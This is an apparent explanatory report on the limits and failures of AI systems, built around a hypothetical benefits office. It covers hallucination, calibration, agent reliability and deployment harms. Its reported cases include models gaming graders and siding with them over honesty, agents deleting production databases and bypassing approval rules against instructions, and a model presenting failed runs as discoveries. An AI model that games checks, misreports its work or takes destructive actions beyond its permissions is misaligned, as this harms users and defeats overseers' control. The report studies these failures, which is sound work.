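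Specialised settings can be harder still. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes research on a generative AI tool built into a hospital's record system. Doctors found it easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored most of each patient's record. The twelve percent rate is about three times Gemini's, but the two may not be comparable, because a rate per answer can differ greatly from a rate per patient or per sentence. A fabrication rate also does not count omissions, which may be as dangerous as inventions.

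In the Stanford tests that Gubailovsky describes, the newest models have almost stopped inventing references, once the best-known kind of fabrication, but lawyers still file false citations in court. Many people use older or cheaper models, or turn off web search, so they may encounter a much higher rate of fabrication than the latest headlines report. Deployers should look for a rate measured on the model and settings they use, and on questions like their own.

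### Calibration

A well-calibrated model states confidence that matches its accuracy. Of all the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent are right. A common measure of the mismatch sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *n* is the total.

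Good overall calibration on a test can also hide poor calibration for particular groups. Suppose the benefits office's model reports 95 per cent confidence in every result. It is right 95 per cent of the time on the test file, so its overall calibration error is zero, but its confidence is 27 percentage points too high for people with irregular wages and 3 points too low for everyone else. If claims later become evenly split between the two groups, the overall error rises to 12 points. The model would still report 95 per cent, so an officer who had learned to trust that figure would have no warning of the change.

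Training on known outcomes pushes models towards calibration. The office's loss function is lowest when the score equals the true frequency. If 70 per cent of a certain kind of claim lead to overpayments, scoring them all at 0.7 gives an average loss of about 0.61 per claim, and scoring them all at 0.9 gives about 0.76. Pretraining has a similar effect on language models. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less calibrated after further training.

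Kalai and Vempala argue that calibrated models must hallucinate. Their sense of calibration concerns the text a model writes. Real documents contain many obscure birthdays, so a model that imitates them will also write many, including ones it has no means of getting right. A chatbot can do better by reporting its uncertainty in words, which is what people usually mean by "calibrated" in everyday use.

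The AA-Omniscience results suggest that models are now much better at declining factual questions. They are less reliable at judging their own work. In one of the tests by Hong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A measure of factual fabrication would not have revealed this mistake, because the runs really had failed and the error was in GPT-6 Astra's confident explanation.

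### Uneven ability

The contrast between AI systems' best and worst performance became especially sharp in 2026. Live Science reported that in September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, which AI agents had found in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

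In the same month as the Riemann proof, Hong (2026) published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reports how six leading models performed on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with about 82 per cent of the marks, while GPT-6.2 Astra got 65 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

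The method explains part of the contrast. For an earlier round in October, Epoch's researchers chose 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and graded each result against a list of things they would check in a colleague's work. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over entirely. The best score in that round was 65 per cent, but the models may have earned their marks on the easier items, so the score does not mean that AI could do 65 per cent of the job. Epoch would have sent every result back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

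There are also reasons not to read too much into the failures. Epoch is a small research organisation with its own style, and its staff judged the work against their own habits. They removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look difficult. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, which suggests rapid progress if the two rounds are comparable.

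A likely cause of the unevenness is how developers train models. A computer can check a proof, or run a program to see whether it passes its tests, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the results. There is no equally reliable automatic test for whether a graph is too cluttered or a research question is worth asking. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that needed judgement.

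Training can also leave a model stronger in one technical field than in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. A deployer who chose a model by its total score might therefore pick the wrong one for writing code.

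The kinds of gaps have also changed. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", where it occurs once. The model answered two or three in each of ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as seven. Language models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so spelling is harder for them than it looks. By late 2026, according to Gubailovsky, models almost always correctly counted the letters in "strawberry", the standard example.

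Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the model's remaining weaknesses were mostly in taste and judgement. Mollick, a business professor, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick's checks found no major errors. But the first version was dull, and the next resembled a children's game. The model also interpreted poems confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself. Mollick was not always sure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste.

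Some of what experts wrote in February 2026 is already out of date. That month a researcher at Epoch tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them. By October, Epoch was using AI for some of its charts. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of games at its basic difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the evaluation organisation METR, found that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A published list of what AI cannot do may be out of date within a year, so a deployer such as the benefits office would get better guidance from a trial on its own benefit claims, repeated whenever it changes the model.

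## Limits in how models pursue goals and act

A model may have all the knowledge a task requires and still do something its developers did not want. The consequences are often worse with agents, which act through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs commands. If the benefits office's chatbot misstates a deadline, an officer may still be able to correct it, but if an agent with access to the payment system acts on a similar mistake, the claimant's payments may stop before an officer can intervene.

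### Intended goals, measured objectives and learned behaviour

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. In a simple version, the training program adjusts the model's parameters after each attempt *a* as follows:

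θ ← θ + η(*r* − *b*)∇log *p*(*a*).

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the model would produce attempt *a*, *r* is the grader's score and *b* is the average score of recent attempts. The update makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average and less likely if it scores below. The developers' intentions affect the update only through *r*.

The intended goal, the measured objective and the learned behaviour can therefore all differ. The benefits office might want an agent to settle claims correctly but score it by how many it closes in a day. An agent that closed difficult claims as "incomplete" would then score well without settling them correctly.

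Even a good measure does not guarantee the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the case of a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right instead, which earned the same reward as long as the coin was at the right end of the level. The X-ray networks that identified hospitals had the same problem.

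Specification gaming means scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers did not want. Højmark and colleagues show an example from the training of OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. During a coding task, the model found a hidden file named grader.py, which contained the checks for its work. One check tested whether the program contained a particular piece of text-processing code, so the model added that code even though it was unrelated to the task. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it does not show how often such gaming happens.

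The grader in this example worked as written. Its programmers could have added a check for irrelevant code, but a model may learn to satisfy each new check in an unwanted way too. Human graders do not solve the problem either, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Models that side with their grader

A reward-seeking model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that in any task, whereas a model that games one test may have learned only a trick for that test. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

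Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate the two by changing what models had learned about their graders. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or recognise the situation as a test.

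In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Before it was given any documents, the late version already broke the promise about as often as it did with the documents about finishing, so those documents did not teach it to do so. The gap arose because the documents about a grader that rewarded honesty made it break the promise less often.

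The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. The results changed much less when the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, which suggests that the later versions were not just better at absorbing documents.

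We cannot infer from these results how the finished o3 behaves, because OpenAI gives its products safety training. The results also may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two results may be compatible.

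In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, propose a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Their framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough.

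As a rough example, suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick for that task can earn a reward 10,000 times. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick for one kind can earn a reward only 100 times, but a habit of working out what the grader will reward can still earn one 10,000 times.

This would be a problem for developers, who often vary the training data to stop models from relying on accidental cues. But a model that works out what the user wants would also score well across many tasks. Variety may therefore not favour a model that works out what the grader wants instead, unless the grader makes mistakes that only a reward-seeking model exploits.

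### Errors in long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so even rare mistakes add up. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right would finish only about 37 per cent of tasks that require 100 correct steps in a row. Cutting its error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that to about 90 per cent.

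Independence is a strong assumption because mistakes tend to cluster. An agent might make no mistakes in nine tasks out of ten, but get 10 per cent of the steps wrong in the tenth because the request is unclear. It would get 99 per cent of all steps right and finish about 90 per cent of its 100-step tasks. The formula is too pessimistic in this case, but it can also be too optimistic, for example if an agent becomes less reliable as a task goes on.

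The assumption that agents never recover is just as strong. If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do damage, its 99 per cent reliability is in effect 99.9 per cent. Such recovery probably helps explain how agents could work on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, since in mathematics an agent can discard a failed argument and try another. Recovery is harder if nothing reveals the mistake or if the action is irreversible.

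*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error by Lovable's coding agent, which wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the publishing process caught the mistake. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

People can help an agent recover from a problem only if they know about it. For example, an agent checking claims at a benefits office might be unable to open one employer's wage file. An officer can phone the employer if the agent reports the problem, but has no reason to call if the agent reports only that it has finished checking the claims.

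### Teams of agents

Developers sometimes divide long tasks among several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of agents often did worse on safety than a single agent running on the same model.

In one experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

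(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to weigh missed cases against money. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones.

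However, more capable models do not always have larger gaps. In a second experiment, the agents had to write a program that recommended popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who do not help because others are present. They had another model read the record of each run. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to discover that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it when they discovered harm. After the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24 to 4 percentage points.

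The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news experiment, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The model that read the sepsis records also had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

Developers usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, but in these teams the manager had assigned eight parts of the program and nobody was responsible for the whole. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety document with a safety lead, an agent with authority to fix any part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They also treated the single agent's trade-off as the right one, though a hospital might prefer another.

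### Text mistaken for instructions

Agents also have to tell their instructions apart from the other text they read. Conventional software usually keeps the two separate. If a claimant types "approve this claim" into the surname box on a benefits form, the database stores those words as a surname. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text, including the developer's rules, the user's request, web pages, emails and the results of its own actions. Developers mark where each part comes from and train the model to give some sources more authority than others. But the model learns this distinction from examples, so it may get it wrong when the text is unfamiliar.

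An agent cannot ignore every instruction in a document, because following such instructions is often its job. An officer might ask it to process a letter according to the attached guidance. The letter may contain instructions too, such as a request to cancel an earlier claim, so the agent has to infer which instructions the officer wants it to follow. It could choose wrongly even when no one means harm, for example by deleting last year's files because a forwarded email asked a colleague to do so.

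Attackers can exploit this weakness by planting instructions where an agent will read them, a technique called prompt injection. An agent may also accept a harmful request because it looks routine. Wang and colleagues describe a financial company whose agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as ordinary administration. The agent did not need a person's approval, and the company's log recorded the export only after the data had left.

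Written prohibitions are unreliable for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a rule in its prompt against the other text there. Unlike withholding a password the agent needs, the rule does not make the forbidden action impossible.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live production database of a company whose founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The instruction had not removed the agent's ability to make changes.

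A similar deletion in 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. The customer, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane says the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment when the agent found mismatched login details. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. To do this, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its backups.

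The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of them. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

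Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had far more access than the job needed. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. If the delay had been in place in April, the agent's deletion could probably have been cancelled before any data was lost.

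Railway's interface worked as specified, since it received a valid token and carried out the command. It is less clear whether the agent broke its rules. One rule that Crane quotes forbade destructive "git commands", which manage versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent may have followed the rule's wording while plainly defeating its purpose.

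When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of their actions. The agent's statement is therefore weak evidence of what caused the deletion, and investigators would learn more from a log of its commands.

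Such cases continued after Railway changed its interface. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Breakdowns between people and agents

Wang and colleagues argue that such failures often depend less on a model's competence than on how much it does before a person is involved again. They examined 695 incidents from two public collections and identified 12 kinds of breakdown between people and AI systems. They also separated low-autonomy incidents, in which a person takes part at each step, from high-autonomy ones, in which the system acts alone for longer. One incident can appear in several rows of the table.

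| Stage | Breakdown | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 63 | 25 |
| | People cannot tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | People cannot see what the system is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | People cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 45 | 36 |
| | The system goes beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
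| After a mistake | Nobody notices the mistake before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| | People see the problem but have no time to step in | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the system or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| | People cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The system's behaviour drifts from its role | 43 | 13 |
| | Permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
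| | People become too dependent on the system | 49 | 5 |

The counts cover only publicly reported cases, so they do not measure how common each breakdown is. Wang and colleagues also excluded incidents that did not arise from interactions between people and agents. Their collection therefore cannot show how often the model alone caused the failure.

The same kind of breakdown can take different forms at different levels of autonomy. A student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both systems went beyond the request. The student could discard the picture, but the journalist had already paid. All 12 kinds of breakdown appear at both levels of autonomy, so giving a system less autonomy may change how it fails without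 preventing failure.

People may also see a problem and still be unable to stop it in time. The Meta researcher whose emails an agent began to delete watched it happen and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. She had to reach her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

People can also disagree about whether a breakdown was the AI's fault. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights when it was assigned to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, it bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, deleted and recreated its working environment, and took down a service in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls", not AI, and says the interruption affected only a cost-tracking tool. A senior employee quoted by The Decoder said engineers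 had let an agent work without intervention in at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

These accounts mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what to blame. Amazon is right that any tool with the same access could have caused the same damage, but an ordinary tool would not have deleted the environment because someone asked it to fix a bug.

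## How a limitation becomes a harm in deployment

A wrong output can harm people only if an organisation has deployed the system where its outputs affect them. A person or another program then has to rely on the output, the checks have to miss the mistake, and the effect has to be hard to undo.

An automated tenant-screening tool wrongly reported that Davone Jackson had an arrest record (Raji, Kumar et al., *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, 2022). Because of the report, Jackson lost a place in low-income housing, and he and his nine-year-old daughter spent nearly a year in a small motel room. If someone had checked the report against court records before the landlord decided, the same error would have been a near miss.

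The benefits office could estimate the harm from its own system by multiplying the steps:

people harmed = *N* × *e* × *m* × *d*.

Here *N* is the number of claims, *e* is the share the system gets wrong, *m* is the share of those mistakes that officers miss, and *d* is the share of missed mistakes that harm someone before the office corrects them. Suppose the system scores 10,000 claims a month and gets 2 per cent wrong. Officers miss a tenth of those 200 mistakes, and half of the 20 they miss cause harm, so the system harms 10 people that month. The other 190 mistakes are near misses. The office could reduce the harm without changing the model, for example by continuing to pay claimants during a review, which would lower *d*.

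### Over-reliance

Improving the model may not reduce the harm, because the quantities in the formula affect each other. Suppose a new version gets 1 per cent of claims wrong instead of 2 per cent. Officers now seldom find a mistake, so they read the files less closely and miss 40 per cent of the errors instead of 10 per cent. The system then harms 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 people a month, twice as many as before.

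People over-rely on automated advice when they give it less scrutiny than its accuracy warrants. They may act on a bad recommendation, or do nothing because no warning appeared. Exaggerated marketing encourages this, and so does the way an organisation divides authority. Idaho used a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and some of them suddenly lost much of their allowance. Raji and colleagues quote an account in which the officials who reviewed appeals regarded questioning a result as "beyond my authority and my expertise". Idaho formally had a human check, but *m* was probably close to 1. The state also treated the formula as a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure, so claimants could not easily find the mistakes.

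### Scale, feedback and updates

A model that misreads wage slips can repeat the mistake in every office that uses it, not just in one officer's cases. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Widespread use can also remove a person's alternatives. An estimated nine out of ten American landlords use automated screening reports, so a tenant with a false record may be refused at the next building too.

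A model's mistakes can also distort the data used to train later models. Suppose the benefits office has 1,000 claimants with regular wages and 1,000 with irregular wages, and 5 per cent of each group receive overpayments. Its model wrongly rates irregular wages as riskier, so officers investigate 300 claims from that group and 100 from the other. If the model is no better than chance within each group, they will find about 15 overpayments among claimants with irregular wages and 5 among the rest. If the office records every uninvestigated claim as correct, its files will show overpayment rates of 1.5 and 0.5 per cent. A model trained on those files will estimate that irregular wages triple the risk, which will give officers even more reason to investigate the same people.

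Fabricated text can spread beyond the document where it first appears. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Researchers may copy the rest into new papers, and developers may train new models on those papers.

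A provider can also update a model without its deployers noticing. If a new version of the benefits model ranks claims better but gives higher scores overall, the office's old threshold of 0.7 might flag twice as many people. No error message would appear, because the software would be working normally. Officers who had learned where the old version went wrong might look for mistakes in the wrong places. A single chatbot update can change the behaviour that millions of people encounter, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did.

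### The assumption that AI works

Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI ethics often skip the question of whether a system works. Much research on fairness, for example, looks for a compromise between accuracy and equal treatment, which assumes that the system was accurate to begin with. Audits of hiring tools check whether the tools select enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether the scores predict who will do the job well. Critics can also help advertise a product by warning about abilities it does not have.

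People who assume that a harmful product works weigh its benefits against its harms. If the product does not work, it has few benefits to weigh, and ordinary consumer protection law may already apply.

Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 incidents that journalists had collected. They kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology led to the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four classes. Because they selected cases of failure, their collection cannot show what share of AI products fail.

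Some products are built for impossible tasks. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face, but there is no plausible connection between faces and criminality for a model to learn. Other tasks are impossible in practice because the necessary data do not exist. Predictive policing would need accurate records of where crimes occur, but victims report some crimes less than others, and police find more crime where they patrol more.

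Engineering failures include bad designs, careless implementation and missing safety features. After reports of cheating in English tests for British visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It judged 58 per cent of 58,459 tests invalid and another 39 per cent questionable. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. If those rates apply to the roughly 34,000 invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. The Home Office nevertheless started cancelling visas. Raji and colleagues criticise the design for putting far more effort into finding cheats than into protecting honest students. Idaho's formula is their example of careless implementation, because its developers had to discard two thirds of their records as faulty and built the formula on the rest. Nest's smoke alarm, which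 users could silence with a wave, had no safeguard to stop other movements from switching it off.

Other failures appear only after deployment. When asked what to do during a seizure, Google's search engine answered with a list of things not to do, because its language model handled negation badly. People have fooled face detection with 3D-printed masks. Users can also cause failures without meaning to. In one year, almost half of the facial recognition searches by Las Vegas police used photographs unsuitable for the system, which made false matches more likely.

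The last class is failures of communication, in which customers get a false picture of what a product can do. The start-up ScaleFactor said its AI could replace accountants, but dozens of human accountants did most of the work. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition product on members of Congress at its default setting, and the system matched 28 of them to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95 or 99 per cent confidence, but it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent, and at least one police client said it had not known to change the default.

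The classes overlap, since a product that attempts an impossible task usually also comes with a false claim. They also cover more than strictly technical failures, because a system can follow a bad design perfectly. Part of the argument is now dated. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of a highly capable AI "extremely premature", but agents have since deleted data while their users told them to stop. Their main question is still useful, because a model that can prove difficult theorems may be unfit for the job a deployer gives it.

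### Required and achievable performance

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking whether a system can work before anyone builds it. The paper defines a mismatch as a gap between the performance a task requires and the performance developers can realistically achieve. A moderately accurate transcript is useful for a voicemail, because the reader can usually guess the garbled words, but inadequate for a court record, where the exact wording matters.

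Saxena and colleagues examined 774 cases, excluding deliberate misuse. Of these, 261 involved harm and the rest were ordinary applications. From these cases they developed seven grids for a design team to fill in. Three cover the main judgements: whether the expected performance is sufficient, how severe the errors would be, and whether accuracy would differ between groups in a way that matters. The other four support those judgements, for instance by having the team consider what information the model lacks and how easily people could detect and repair its mistakes.

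Two models in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, illustrate the method. Both use public records to estimate a child's chance of entering foster care. Child welfare hotline staff use one, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide whether to investigate a family. A high score requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides this through a separate process. A false alarm could contribute to separating a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The other model, Hello Baby, identifies parents of newborns who might want support. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary offer, which parents can decline, and families the model misses can still use services open to everyone. Both models rely on incomplete and biased records, but only the screening tool needs a level of accuracy that such records are unlikely to support.

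Saxena and colleagues assessed both models after the screening tool had already drawn heavy criticism. A team that hoped to build such a tool might fill in the same grids more optimistically. What models can do also changes quickly, although the accuracy required of a court record stays the same. Saxena and colleagues concluded that sorting *Star Wars* films by release date and story order required a common-sense understanding of time that language models could not have. That conclusion now looks doubtful, so a team should test current models before it rules an idea out.

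### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's fact sheet gave the model's accuracy as 76 to 83 per cent. A University of Michigan team tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and in 2021 reported an accuracy of 63 per cent, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

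Like those in the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, these percentages measure how well the model ranks patients, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. MedCity News (2021) described the result as the share of patients the model classified correctly, which is a different measure.

The model identified only 33 per cent of patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. MedCity News reports that it raised alerts for nearly a fifth of all patients. At these rates, in a group of 1,000 patients, the model would flag about 180, of whom roughly 22 would have sepsis. It would miss about 44 others who had sepsis.

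Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The dispute was partly about the standard for judging the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise to show when the illness began. The Michigan team also excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could partly infer sepsis from treatment a doctor had already started. The model may have performed as specified under Epic's standard, but a hospital that bought it for early warnings could reasonably have expected more.

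A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The model identified only 7 per cent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, compared with 33 per cent of sepsis patients overall. Many of the patients who were hard for clinicians to identify seem to have been hard for the model to identify too. But many patients whom the model missed probably came to no harm as a result, because a clinician noticed the sepsis anyway.

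The study measured predictions, not injuries. One plausible cause of injury is alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings because so many are false. Saxena and colleagues state that the model caused alert fatigue, but MedCity News says only that the model's alerts may have contributed to it.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests in which the first version scored from 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 per cent. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It scored between 82 and 92 per cent, broadly in line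 with Epic's own figures, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the first version.

Most alerts would still be false. Wong and colleagues chose a threshold for each health system at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. The figures are low because sepsis is uncommon. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the share of them the model flags and *q* the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, the chance that a flagged patient has sepsis is

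*ps*/[*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

At the University of Michigan, 4.1 per cent of patients had sepsis. The model flagged 60 per cent of them, but it also wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the patients without sepsis. Because most patients did not have sepsis, the false alarms far outnumbered the correct ones, and only about 13 per cent of flagged patients had it.

The alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases also differed greatly between sites. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. A hospital that copied another's threshold, or kept its old one after an update, might miss many more cases or receive far more alerts than it expected.

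Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and so help make its own prediction look correct. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small, though the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first. It is still unclear whether either version reduces deaths.

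### Fabricated court citations

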